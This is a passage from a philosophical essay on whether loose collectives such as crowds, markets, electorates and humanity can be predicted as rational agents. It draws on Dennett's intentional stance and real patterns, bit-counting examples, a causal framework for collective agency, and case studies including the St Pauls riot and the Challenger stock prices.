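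This is good evidence that the wording of the original sentences exaggerated the effect of "feeling", but it doesn't show that people ascribe feelings to groups as readily as beliefs. Some of Arico's sentences without the word "feeling" still described feelings, such as "The battalion is in excruciating pain" and "Jamba Juice had great joy". Arico reports that the philosopher Uriah Kriegel raised a similar worry. Judging by its statistics, the study also had only about 60 participants, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

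Arico's explanation, the Agency Model, is that people use superficial cues to categorize things as agents, and ascribe mental states to whatever they have categorized this way. People don't usually categorize groups as agents, but context can make them more likely to. Arico concedes that his results fit another explanation just as well, which is that someone who agrees that the Giants felt proud after winning the Super Bowl may be using "felt proud" in a looser sense than usual.

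Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, argue that the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a collectivity is to some extent culturally specific. Knobe and Prinz, who discussed the study's results before publication, report that participants in Hong Kong also resisted ascribing phenomenal states to groups, but distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did. The surveys were in English, and according to Arico the East Asian participants were students in English-speaking courses at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, so they may not be typical of people in Hong Kong or in East Asia more broadly.

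### Whether people mean the group or its members

"The battalion is in excruciating pain from the attack" could sound natural simply because the soldiers are in pain. If people always understood sentences about groups this way, Quinton would be right that such sentences are indirectly about the members.

Jenkins and colleagues (2014) found that people were sometimes willing to ascribe a mental state to a group but not to any of its members. In a separate brain-imaging experiment, regions associated with thinking about other people's minds, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction, responded about as much to groups as to individuals. The imaging result is less helpful for deciding whether Quinton was right, because someone who took a sentence about a company to be about its employees would also be thinking about minds, and might well use the same regions.

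Another test uses the Knobe effect, which is that people are more likely to say someone brought about a side effect intentionally if it was bad than if it was good. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports the same asymmetry in judgments about groups. It persisted when participants ascribed the intention, or the praise or blame, to the group as a whole and not to each member (*non-distributively*). The paper concludes that people tend not to think of a group's intentions as intentions that each member has.

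The trade-off that Waytz and Young found supports the same conclusion. If a group's mind were only shorthand for its members' minds, the two ratings would probably rise together, but they moved in opposite directions. This evidence is indirect, however, because participants rated a general capacity to think and plan. Someone who grants a company that capacity could still understand "the company is worried" as a remark about its managers.

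Even people who mean the individual members when they talk about a group may misjudge them. Phillips describes a study in which Crawford and colleagues (2002) paired photographs of people from two groups with descriptions of their behavior. Some participants read that the members were much alike, and others that they held different opinions and acted in different ways. Participants then had to remember a word, such as "lazy", that appeared with each photograph. If the word fitted what another member had done, they remembered it better when the group seemed unified, apparently because they had already extended the trait from one member to the rest. Someone who sees a few angry protesters in a tightly packed march may similarly conclude that the whole crowd is angry, though a poll of the marchers might show otherwise.

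### Loose collectives in ordinary practice

Acme is a company, and Arico's groups included a sorority, a battalion and the F.B.I., but no loose collective such as a crowd, market or public. We therefore don't know whether people would find it as natural to say that a crowd intends something as to say that Acme does, or whether they would take such a sentence to be about the crowd itself.

Waytz and Young included loose collectives, such as brunettes, car owners and Twitter users, alongside Burger King and the U.S. Navy. Ratings of group mind correlated closely with cohesion across the whole list. Organized groups probably tend to seem more cohesive, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether people care about cohesion or organization. A school of fish is more informative because it has no roles, votes or spokesperson, yet participants ascribed a fair amount of mind to it when the fish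 swam in coordination.

People therefore seem to draw a different, less sharp line than Tollefsen does. They ascribe less mind to most loose collectives than to most organized groups, but the difference is a matter of degree and depends partly on appearances. They might well see more of a mind in a crowd chanting in unison than in a committee that is always quarreling, although only the committee can adopt a position and correct it.

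Markets are an exception to this pattern. Traders are scattered and compete with one another, so a market provides few of Campbell's cues, but financial journalists ascribe fears and hopes to markets every day. Perhaps having a name helps, as it did for the Baby Boomers. Context may also help, as it did for Arico's sentences, since a reporter who writes that the market is nervous usually adds what it is nervous about. Neither explanation depends on whether the market behaves like a rational agent.

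### From facts about ascribers to facts about groups

According to *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy*, Knobe and Prinz wanted to study people's intuitions for their own sake, whatever they might imply for philosophical accounts of consciousness. Someone who uses such results to argue that groups have minds must also assume that people are good at telling which groups have them.

There are reasons to doubt this. Cues such as shared housing affect people's judgments, and a shared label can make the same people seem more like a group. Waytz and Young also point out that research on groups' actual capacities finds that they are either unrelated or positively related to members' capacities. If so, people may be wrong to ascribe less mind to members when they ascribe more to the group. Not everyone ascribes minds to groups, either. Dissenting in *Citizens United*, the 2010 U.S.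 Supreme Court case on corporate political spending, Justice Stevens denied that corporations have beliefs or desires.

The cues may show that a crowd is one thing without showing that it has a mind. People who share a fate and move together often form a real unit, and Campbell used his criteria to argue that groups are as real as physical objects. But he also applied them to stones and teacups. A teacup has no beliefs, even though its parts stay close together and share a fate when it falls.

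The experiments are more useful for finding out what people mean. Quinton's account is partly a claim about what speakers mean, so evidence that people ascribe a state to a group and deny it to every member counts directly against it. They can also weaken an argument against group minds. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian note that critics of functionalism often rely on the intuition that a collectivity can't be conscious, and an intuition that varies between cultures is a weak basis for that conclusion.

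The findings give the minimal view much less support. Matching shirts wouldn't influence Byrne's ideal interpreter, and a sentence can sound natural to survey participants even if it is false or they don't take it literally. Support for the minimal view would have to come from an experiment in which participants predict what a crowd or a market will do next, and those who treat it as a rational agent predict more accurately than those who don't.

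## How much predictive success an ascription needs

Treating something as a rational agent can yield perfect but uninformative predictions. Dennett showed this in 1981 with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If correct predictions were enough to make something a believer, everything would be a believer, including the lectern.

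*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that any system, modeled as something that receives inputs and produces outputs, can be interpreted as pursuing a goal. To interpret it, an observer supplies an imagined environment and a goal such that the system's behavior gives it the best possible chance of reaching the goal. If the system is deterministic, at least one interpretation fits only its actual behavior, because in it the system believes that doing anything else would leave it no chance of success. An observer could interpret any crowd this way after the fact. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an interpretation would rarely if ever be useful, but their framework can't yet rank interpretations as better or worse.

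### Predictive power we did not already have

Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we picked a belief and a desire to match. With people, animals and computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behavior. The minimal view therefore needs a stronger test than reliable prediction. An ascription to a crowd or a market has to provide a *predictive gain*, meaning that it lets us predict something we can't already predict from simpler descriptions or from descriptions of the members.

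The predictions must be numerous and varied, but they can be inexact. Dennett concedes that we can't use the stance to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but we may be able to predict with some confidence that she won't buy utilities today. We could credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same device, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little makes those beliefs about temperature in particular. Dennett thinks that a system's beliefs become more definite as it gains more ways of learning about the world and acting on it. Someone who says that the market fears inflation because bond prices have fallen is in much the same position as someone interpreting the thermostat. The fall would also fit a fear of default, and the interpreter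 would need to see further behavior to tell the two apart.

Whether an ascription adds predictive power also seems to depend on who is predicting. Dennett's Martians, who come from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, predict everything from physics. They could see Wall Street as nothing but particles and still predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, so they would gain nothing by treating brokers as believers. It would be odd to conclude that brokers have beliefs from our point of view and none from theirs. Dennett replies that by tracking only particles, the Martians would miss something real, namely that many physically different events are interchangeable. A broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have used countless other finger movements and tones of voice, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have carried on just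 the same.

Backes turns Dennett's repair against group belief in what he calls the *predictive power challenge*. To predict what a group will do, he argues, we first have to make assumptions about what its members believe and want. Those assumptions are already enough to make the prediction, so ascribing attitudes to the group adds nothing. On his view, once we know what Ford's executives want and expect, we can predict the discount without supposing that Ford itself wants or believes anything, just as we can predict what the lectern will do without ascribing attitudes to it.

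The challenge depends on interpreting the members first. Tollefsen's observer, who starts with Ford itself, can also predict the discount, and would then gain little by learning what the executives think. Backes does have a reason to start with the members, since everyone agrees that they have beliefs, whereas group beliefs would add to what we think exists. But if a sufficient lower-level description always made a higher-level one redundant, the Martians' physics would make the brokers' beliefs redundant too. An interpreter of groups can adapt Dennett's reply to the Martians. If many different combinations of members' attitudes would lead a group to do the same thing, someone who only lists those attitudes has missed a pattern.

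Backes accepts that a group would be a problem for him if we could predict it as a rational agent but couldn't predict its members that way. He thinks whether any such group exists is largely an open question. Large populations may not be examples, even though nobody can find out what millions of people believe, because an observer rarely needs to know this to predict what they will do. We can predict the rush hour from a single assumption about a typical commuter, which is about as simple as any desire we could ascribe to the traffic.

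### Gods

*Can Fictional Superhuman Agents have Mental States? (2017)* extends Tollefsen's reasoning to gods. Tollefsen starts from the way people talk about groups, and people talk about what gods want and intend in much the same way. The paper answers the objection that groups exist and gods don't by arguing that both exist because of the norm-laden stories people tell about them and the institutionalized actions they carry out. It concludes that a god, like a legal fiction, is "fictional but real". Some readers will instead see this conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises.

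The minimal view can lead to the same conclusion without relying on how people talk. A temple's priests might teach that its god wants to keep the temple's land. An observer who treats the god as an agent with that desire can predict that the temple will refuse every offer for the land. If reliable prediction is enough, the god has at least one desire.

This argument fails if an ascription has to improve prediction. The observer had to learn what the priests believe about the god before she could ascribe the desire, and the priests' belief already predicts the refusals. But anyone who dismisses gods for this reason has to apply the same test to groups. If an observer can find out what the public wants only by asking people what they think it wants, ascribing that desire to the public doesn't improve her predictions either.

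### Real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a more precise account of what the Martians miss. It describes six frames, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed the same five black squares in every frame, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row, and added random noise. The squares are obvious in the frame with 1% noise, but nobody could tell that the frame with 50% noise ever had them.

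Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A shorter message can convey the frame with 1% noise by stating the design and listing the few dots that depart from it. With 50% noise, the list of exceptions is so long that this method saves nothing. Dennett adopts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series. Conversely, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw data, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The pattern would still be there even if we converted a frame into digits that looked random to us.

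When we apply this to behavior, the design is a set of beliefs and desires, and the exceptions are the times the system doesn't act as a rational agent with those attitudes would. Success comes in degrees. Dennett says that in chess the stance usually eliminates only about ninety percent of an opponent's legal moves. If every legal move were otherwise equally likely, that would still save about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) per move.

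Counting bits also penalizes ascriptions tailored to the data. Dennett considers a scheme that gives every frame a name, such as "F", and sends only the name. "F" is short, but a scheme that could name every possible frame would need names as long as 900 bits. Likewise, an interpreter who invents a new desire whenever a public does something unexpected has to add each one to the description, which will end up about as long as a list of everything the public did.

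But comparing a description with the raw data doesn't rule out ascribing desires to the lectern. Listing 1,000 observations of whether it moved takes 1,000 bits, and describing it as an agent that wants to stay where it is takes far fewer. By Dennett's 1991 criterion, that description captures a real pattern. The description "it never moves" is shorter still and predicts just as well, which is why we shouldn't take the lectern's desire seriously. To decide whether beliefs and desires are worth ascribing, we have to compare the description that uses them with a rival description.

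### Counting the bits

In an invented case, an observer records whether a crowd gathers in a certain square on each of 1,000 evenings. She proposes that the crowd wants news and believes someone will speak in the square on any day the government has met. This model takes 40 bits to state and is right on 90% of evenings. A rival observer's rule, "same as last time", takes 10 bits and is right on 88%.

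Anyone who wants to reconstruct the full record from a model also needs to know when the model was wrong. If it is right with frequency *p* and its errors follow no further pattern, the corrections take about

1,000 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

When *p* = 0.9, the corrections take 469 bits. That is a lot for a model that is right 90% of the time, because the corrections have to specify which 100 of the 1,000 evenings it predicted wrongly.

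| Description | Bits to state it | Evenings predicted correctly | Bits for corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening-by-evening record | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| Beliefs and desires | 40 | 90% | 469 | 509 |
| "Same as last time" | 10 | 88% | 529 | 539 |
| "Same as last time", if slightly more accurate | 10 | 89% | 500 | 510 |

Ascribing beliefs and desires saves 491 bits compared with the raw record, but the rule "same as last time" saves 461 bits without mentioning either. The predictive gain is therefore about 30 bits, or 3% of the record, and nearly all of it would disappear if "same as last time" were right on just ten more evenings. The gain would look much larger against a weaker rule such as "always yes", which might take 5 bits to state and be right on 60% of evenings. That rule would need about 976 bits in all, so the beliefs and desires would seem to gain 467.

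The gain also depends on the length of the record. The belief-desire model takes 30 more bits to state than the rule and saves about 0.06 bits per evening, so it needs about 500 evenings to make up the difference. Over 100 evenings, it would need about 87 bits in total, compared with 63 for the rule. This is a problem for anyone who infers a detailed set of values from a few dozen major decisions by a civilization. The number of bits needed to state a model also depends on the language. A language with one short word for "wants news" would shorten the description of the crowd's desire, and the choice of language could reverse a difference as small as 30 bits.

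We also can't use the bit count to determine whether the attitudes belong to the crowd or to the individuals in it. "People who want news go to the square when they expect a speaker" makes the same predictions as the model of the crowd in about the same number of bits. Backes would say that we need only the individual version, and nothing in this record is evidence against that view.

So far the observers have described only evenings they had already recorded. The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett proposed *projectability* as well as economy of description as a criterion for real patterns. A projectable pattern extends to new cases. An observer could test for projectability by fitting a model to the first 500 evenings and scoring its predictions for the rest.

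The observer must also decide what the events are before the count can begin. Our observer had to decide how many people make a crowd, and whether it is still the same crowd if different people turn up. Millhouse (2021) proposes a criterion that covers this step, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. If an observer needed a long list of special cases to identify "the public's decisions", her interpretation would do badly on this criterion, even if a simple set of desires explained the decisions on her list.

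Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that doesn't involve comparing predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't directly observe everything that matters.) A system passes if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that change in accordance with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and if the system acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal. The beliefs can be false as long as they are consistent. To apply the test, the observer has to know how the internal states change, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. For a market, it isn't even clear which facts about the traders would make up its internal state.

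### Predicting the effects of a change

Predicting "same as last time" is little help in working out what the crowd will do if the government starts announcing its decisions on the radio. The belief-desire model suggests that people will stop gathering in the square because they can get the news at home. An ascription may therefore be worth having even if it hardly shortens the record of past events.

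Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, build such questions into a definition of a collective agent. They mainly worry that several AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals none of them has individually, but the definitions apply to people too. Their approach is behavioral, like the minimal view. They count a group as an agent when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does.

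Their models contain two kinds of variables. *Object variables* describe what happens, such as how much a country pollutes. *Mechanism variables* describe how it comes about, such as the policy that determines the country's pollution. A *context* is a setting of all the other mechanisms. A mechanism is an *agent* with utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome, if it responds rationally to *U* in every context. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use the best-response standard of rationality, on which the policy *s* in context *c* must satisfy

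*s* ∈ argmax over *s*′ of E[*U* | *s*′, *c*],

so that no alternative policy *s*′ has higher expected utility in that context.

By this definition everything is an agent, for much the same reason that the lectern seemed to be one. If *U* gives every outcome the same value, every policy maximizes it. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that describing something this way makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one that also responds differently to the same immediate circumstances in at least two contexts. The lectern fails this condition because it stays put in every context. A weather vane turns with the wind, but it fails too because it responds to a given wind in the same way whatever the context. The condition is still weak, because a mechanism whose responses vary senselessly with context counts as a non-trivial agent. A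 constant utility function makes those responses optimal.

One way to define a collective agent is to compare a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is a single agent. The simpler model is an *abstraction* of the detailed one if the two agree under intervention. Suppose a tax makes citizens less keen on pollution. We could work out how the citizens would respond and translate the result into their country's pollution, or we could translate the tax into a change in the country's preferences and work out what a rational country with those preferences would do. If the simpler model is an abstraction, both calculations give the same probabilities for each level of pollution. This has to hold for every intervention that the translation covers, and when nobody intervenes. In a *strong* abstraction, every change to the group's model also corresponds to some change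 in the detailed model.

Sharing a goal isn't enough to make the members of a public a collective agent in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent who controlled both choices would choose 1 for both. But two players who each make the best response to the other's choice can also get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The single-agent model leaves out this possibility, so it is not an abstraction of the pair. The model would be one if each player chose on the assumption that the other would adapt.

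A group can act as if it had a goal that none of its members has. In a common type of machine-learning system, an *actor* takes whichever action a *critic* rates most highly, and the critic's utility depends only on how accurately it predicts rewards. Neither part is maximizing reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step case, that a single agent maximizing reward is a strong abstraction of the two together. A defender of group attitudes could cite this as a case where no member has the goal that best summarizes what the group does.

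They also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. Proposition 16 starts from a strong abstraction and adds two assumptions:

- The translation never merges different circumstances to which the members respond into a single circumstance for the group. (In mathematical terms, it is *injective* on these circumstances.)
- Each member's mechanism is *independent*, meaning that it stays the same in every context.

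The group is therefore at most a trivial agent. If nothing that happened elsewhere would change how any member responds to her circumstances, nothing would change how the group responds to its own.

The proof starts with any two contexts for the group. Because the abstraction is strong, each context can be produced by an intervention on the detailed model. The members' mechanisms are independent, so the members respond to given circumstances in the same way under both interventions. This remains true after translation, because the translation keeps different circumstances distinct. The group therefore responds to given circumstances in the same way in both contexts and, since the two contexts were arbitrary, in all contexts.

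If the translation merged different circumstances, a group could appear to adapt when nobody in it does. For example, people might always carry umbrellas in the rain and only then, while the group's model records only whether it is day or night. When the climate gets wetter, the group will carry umbrellas on more days, as if it had adopted a new daytime policy. Someone who interprets a population from coarse data can easily mistake fixed habits for a purpose in this way.

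Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example of a theorem that rules out higher-level agency, and want a more complete theory. Traders and voters adapt to what happens around them, so the independence assumption doesn't hold for them, and we can't use the proposition to decide whether markets or electorates are agents.

### Five simulated countries

To show how the framework can measure collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes. A citizen's utility is

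*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is her own country's pollution and *Q* is the total for all five. She benefits from her country's pollution up to a point, but the total harms her. The values of *a*, *b* and *d* differ between citizens, and the interventions reduce *a*, as a tax or a public campaign might.

The detailed model calculates a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own vote. The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 sample interventions how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The researchers then tested the resulting predictions on 500 new interventions, under three voting rules:

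- Under *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting*, citizens report their utility functions, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Monetary transfers give everyone a reason to report honestly.
- Under *median voting*, the country adopts the middle vote.
- Under *random dictator*, the country picks one citizen at random and follows her preferences.

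The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur without intervention, or the average level in the case of random dictator. The table shows the mean absolute error, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error when treating countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

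The success under VCG is almost guaranteed because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each of them. A country that maximizes this sum is therefore exactly the kind of agent the simpler model describes, and the remaining error comes from estimating the translation. Median voting is a better test, because a country that follows its median vote need not behave like an agent with such a utility function. Under random dictator, a country acts on one rational person's preferences each time, but the person keeps changing. Judging by the size of the baseline error, the choice of dictator affects pollution much more than the interventions do.

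As with the crowd in the square, the size of these improvements depends on what the method is compared with. The baseline ignores the interventions, so almost any method that takes them into account might beat it. An obvious alternative would be a neural network that predicts pollution directly from the interventions, without treating the countries as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from assuming agency. Backes could also object that their network receives the change in every citizen's preferences, so its predictions about the group rely on information about its members.

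The simulation provides even less evidence about unorganized populations. Each country has a voting rule that turns its citizens' preferences into one pollution level. The results suggest that predictability depends heavily on this rule, since similar citizens were predictable as one agent under median voting but not under random dictator. A crowd or a public has no such rule. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers and a school of fish avoiding a predator as groups to which we might intuitively ascribe agency, but they tested neither. They describe the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity ahead of realism. A similar test on a market would require changing real traders' incentives and comparing two forecasts based on the same information, only one of which treats the market as an agent.

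## Crowds, markets, publics and humanity as test cases

A riot, a fall in share prices, a run of election results and the world's response to two kinds of pollution are better tests of whether loose collectives are predictable as rational agents than an invented crowd and five simulated countries, which can't show this for any real collective. We can easily think of beliefs and desires that would make sense of each case, but it is much harder to find a prediction that depends on them.

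### A riot with selective targets

In *The Crowd* (1895), the French writer Gustave Le Bon argued that people in a crowd lose their separate personalities. Feelings spread among them by contagion, and a collective mind takes over that is more impulsive and less intelligent than its members. If he was right, a rioting crowd would attack whatever happened to excite it, and an onlooker could seldom predict its targets.

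In April 1980 a riot broke out after police raided a café in St Pauls, a poor district of Bristol, England. The social psychologist Stephen Reicher studied it in a 1984 paper and found that the crowd was selective about its targets. According to the Open University's *Social identities and the dynamics of crowds*, people attacked the police, financial institutions and symbols of luxury. They described themselves as members of the St Pauls community, which for some of them meant being oppressed by the police, exploited by financial institutions and poor in an affluent society.

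An interpreter could say that the crowd wanted to strike back at whoever kept St Pauls poor, and believed that the police and the banks were responsible. On that reading, a bank was in more danger than a neighbor's house, which Le Bon's theory gives no reason to expect. Le Bon says the crowd has a mind, but the crowd he describes is like List's stampede, which has no goal. Reicher rejects Le Bon's account, yet the crowd he describes suits the intentional stance quite well.

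Reicher's own explanation is about individuals. People who think of themselves as members of a group follow that group's norms, and the norms of St Pauls made some targets legitimate and others not. This predicts the same targets as ascribing desires to the crowd, and it may also predict more, such as who will join in and who will stand aside. *The evolving normative dimensions of “riot”* describes how later researchers developed Reicher's analysis into the elaborated social identity model, which is meant to explain changes in a crowd's behavior as well as its patterns. Someone who interprets only the crowd has to ascribe a new desire to it whenever it turns to a new kind of target.

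The interpretation also came after the event. If the only evidence that the crowd wanted to strike at banks is that it attacked banks, the desire explains very little. The participants' statements about themselves are independent evidence, but about the participants rather than the crowd. A fairer test would have been to have an observer who knew the district's grievances rank its buildings by risk before the riot started.

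Police officers' predictions about a crowd can affect what happens. *Crowd action as intergroup process* (1998) reports that officers regard all crowds as potentially dangerous and, once there is conflict, regard everyone in the crowd as equally dangerous. Their tactics also make it difficult to tell individuals or subgroups apart, so they treat the crowd as a homogeneous whole, which can escalate the conflict. Suppose a commander decides that a mostly peaceful crowd wants a fight, and orders a charge. People who had little in common may then fight back together. His prediction comes true, but the fight is poor evidence that the crowd wanted one before the charge.

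### Share prices after the Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. The next day's *New York Times* reported that there were no ideas yet about the cause. A presidential commission took more than four months to conclude that seals in the booster rockets, made by Morton Thiokol, had lost their resilience in the cold. But Maloney and Mulherin (2003) show in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* that by the end of the day of the explosion, Thiokol's share price had fallen far more than those of the other three main contractors.

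| Company | Role in the shuttle program | Share of sales from NASA | Largest price drop by 12:06 p.m. | Change over the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.53% | 5.05% | −2.14% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 10.95% | 8.51% | −3.25% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.86% | 6.12% | −2.48% |
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.23% | Trading halted | −11.86% |

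The New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Thiokol at 11:52 because there were too many sellers. By 12:36, when a trade was recorded on another exchange, Thiokol was down about 6% from its price before the explosion, similar to the earlier falls of the other three companies. The others then recovered most of their losses, while Thiokol kept falling. Over the next two months, Thiokol's price stayed down, and the others did at least as well as the market as a whole.

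It is natural to say that the market believed Thiokol was responsible. Anyone who attributed that belief to the market on the evening of January 28 could have predicted the commission's conclusion without knowing what any trader thought. Even with detailed trading records, Maloney and Mulherin couldn't identify who brought the information to the market. Thiokol's engineers had recommended postponing that morning's launch because of the cold, but company insiders reported no sales for that day, though junior managers and engineers didn't have to report their trades. This is close to the kind of case a defender of the minimal view needs.

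A rival explanation is that investors expected NASA to cut back the shuttle program and sold the company that depended on it most. Thiokol would then have fallen furthest whichever part had failed. Maloney and Mulherin reply that the difference in dependence is too small to explain the gap. The other three firms lost about a quarter of a percent for each percentage point of their sales that came from NASA, and at that rate Thiokol would have fallen by only about 4.5%. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005), the journalist James Surowiecki, who retold the story in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, accepted that dependence on the shuttle might explain part of the gap, but pointed out that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals.

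The size of the fall is therefore some evidence that investors blamed the boosters, though a price doesn't show why people sold. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, another study of the same shares, concludes more cautiously that the market identified Thiokol within days as the firm "most likely to be affected", which could be true of a blameless company. Maloney and Mulherin add that the fall reduced Thiokol's value by about $200 million, and that the disaster eventually cost it about the same: $7 million in settlements, $10 million forfeited to NASA, $40 million in profit forgone on repairs and $150 million in profit on a contract it didn't bid for. The match is impressive, but most of the total comes from the last item, which they estimated with hindsight.

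It is also a single case. A random guess among the four companies would have had a one in four chance of being right, and people might not still discuss the episode if Rockwell's stock had fallen the most.

Even if the market did get it right, it predicted what a commission would find, whereas the intentional stance is supposed to predict what the believer will do. Using a share price to predict the commission's report is more like using a barometer to predict rain. Ascribing beliefs to the market gives us little help in predicting the market's own behavior. In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to predict which way they will move next, and today's price is about as good a forecast as any. The better the market is at forming beliefs, the less ascribing them helps us predict its prices.

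Ascribing the belief to the market could still help us predict how prices would respond to news. If the commission had unexpectedly blamed the fuel tank, Martin Marietta's shares would presumably have fallen and Thiokol's would have risen. But anyone's estimate of what those shares were worth would have changed in the same way. We can predict the price changes from the fact that traders sell what they think is overpriced, without ascribing beliefs or desires to the market.

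### Voters who choose divided government

When one party wins the American presidency and another wins Congress, commentators sometimes say that the voters chose divided government. Taken literally, this means the electorate wanted neither party to have too much power and believed that splitting power between them would prevent it.

An election can produce a divided government that hardly anyone wants. Suppose 100 people vote for a president and a legislature. Forty-five vote for party A in both contests, 47 vote for party B in both, and the other eight vote for A's presidential candidate and B's legislators. A wins the presidency by 53 votes to 47, and B wins the legislature by 55 to 45, although 92 of the 100 voted for one party to control both. Even the other eight may have split their votes because they liked their local candidate, not because they wanted divided government.

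The ascription could still be justified if it predicted later votes. In five of the six presidential elections from 1968 to 1988, Americans elected a president of one party and gave the other control of at least one house of Congress. An interpreter in 1990 might reasonably have concluded that the electorate wanted divided government and would keep voting for it. But five of the six presidential elections from 2004 to 2024 gave a single party the presidency and both houses (counting the evenly split Senate of 2021 as Democratic). To keep the ascription, the interpreter has to add that the electorate changed its mind, and the original ascription gives no way to predict when that would happen.

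The president's party lost seats in the House of Representatives in 18 of the 20 midterm elections from 1946 to 2022. Midterms look like a more promising case because it is as if voters were restoring a balance, but the simple rule that the president's party loses seats predicts the results better than a desire for divided government does. An electorate with that desire would have no reason to punish the president's party when the government was already divided. Yet in 1958 and 1974, Republican presidents already faced Democratic Congresses, and their party lost more than 40 House seats each time.

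A defender could ascribe a different desire, such as a wish for moderate policies, which might give voters a reason to weaken the president's party further. That fits the midterms better, but only because it yields the same prediction as the simpler rule. It also assumes a stable majority preference, although with three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some individual voters may well split their votes to keep both parties in check. A survey could show how many do, but it would measure the desires of those individual voters.

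### Humanity, ozone and climate

Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, suggests that it may make sense to adopt a *collective stance* alongside Dennett's intentional stance. His example, taken from Gaines (1994), is to view the human species as "a single organism". He adds that philosophers dispute whether collectives have intentional states. Viewing humanity as an organism would at least give an interpreter a starting point, since Dennett's method begins with desires for survival and the absence of pain. By that method, humanity ought to want to avoid serious damage to the conditions it lives in. When scientists find that a product causes such damage, humanity ought to believe them and stop using it.

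This works well for the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it, and in 1985 researchers reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Every UN member state eventually joined, and production of the substances the protocol covers has almost ended.

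The same reasoning fails for climate change. Governments signed a convention on it in 1992 and have negotiated ever since, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. An interpreter could say that humanity values cheap energy more than a stable climate, cares little about the distant future or doesn't really believe the scientists. Any of these would fit, but the interpreter would be choosing among them after seeing the emissions, and each makes the description longer. We also have very few actions by humanity as a whole to test the choice against, and this problem is worse for anyone who ascribes purposes to civilizations.

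Incentives are a better basis for prediction. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone, so each government has a reason to leave the cutting to others. An observer could have predicted from these facts that the climate problem would be harder to solve than the ozone problem, without deciding what humanity wants.

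Even the ozone case is weaker evidence that humanity is an agent than it first appears. States negotiated the protocol, and its members meet regularly to decide how to change it. Humanity became predictable on ozone by adopting a procedure for making decisions about it, and to that extent it stopped being a loose collective.

### Pettit on talking to groups

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed a theory of group agency with List, denies that markets and electorates are agents, although we readily speak of what they think or choose. In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, he distinguishes two kinds of evidence that something is an agent. We can observe that it behaves as a rational agent would, or we can deal with it as one person deals with another. Both may matter for individual people, but he argues that only evidence of interpersonal interaction can establish a group's agency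 in practice. That interaction may be direct or indirect, so we needn't have dealt with the group ourselves.

Samsung's letter about its recalled phones is an interaction of this kind. Pettit does not regard group agents as fictions or as fronts for individuals, and he concludes that all the ones we recognize can make contracts and commitments. But nobody can ask the electorate why it chose divided government, or get it to promise to do so again. If a commentator misreads an election, no one can correct her on the electorate's behalf.

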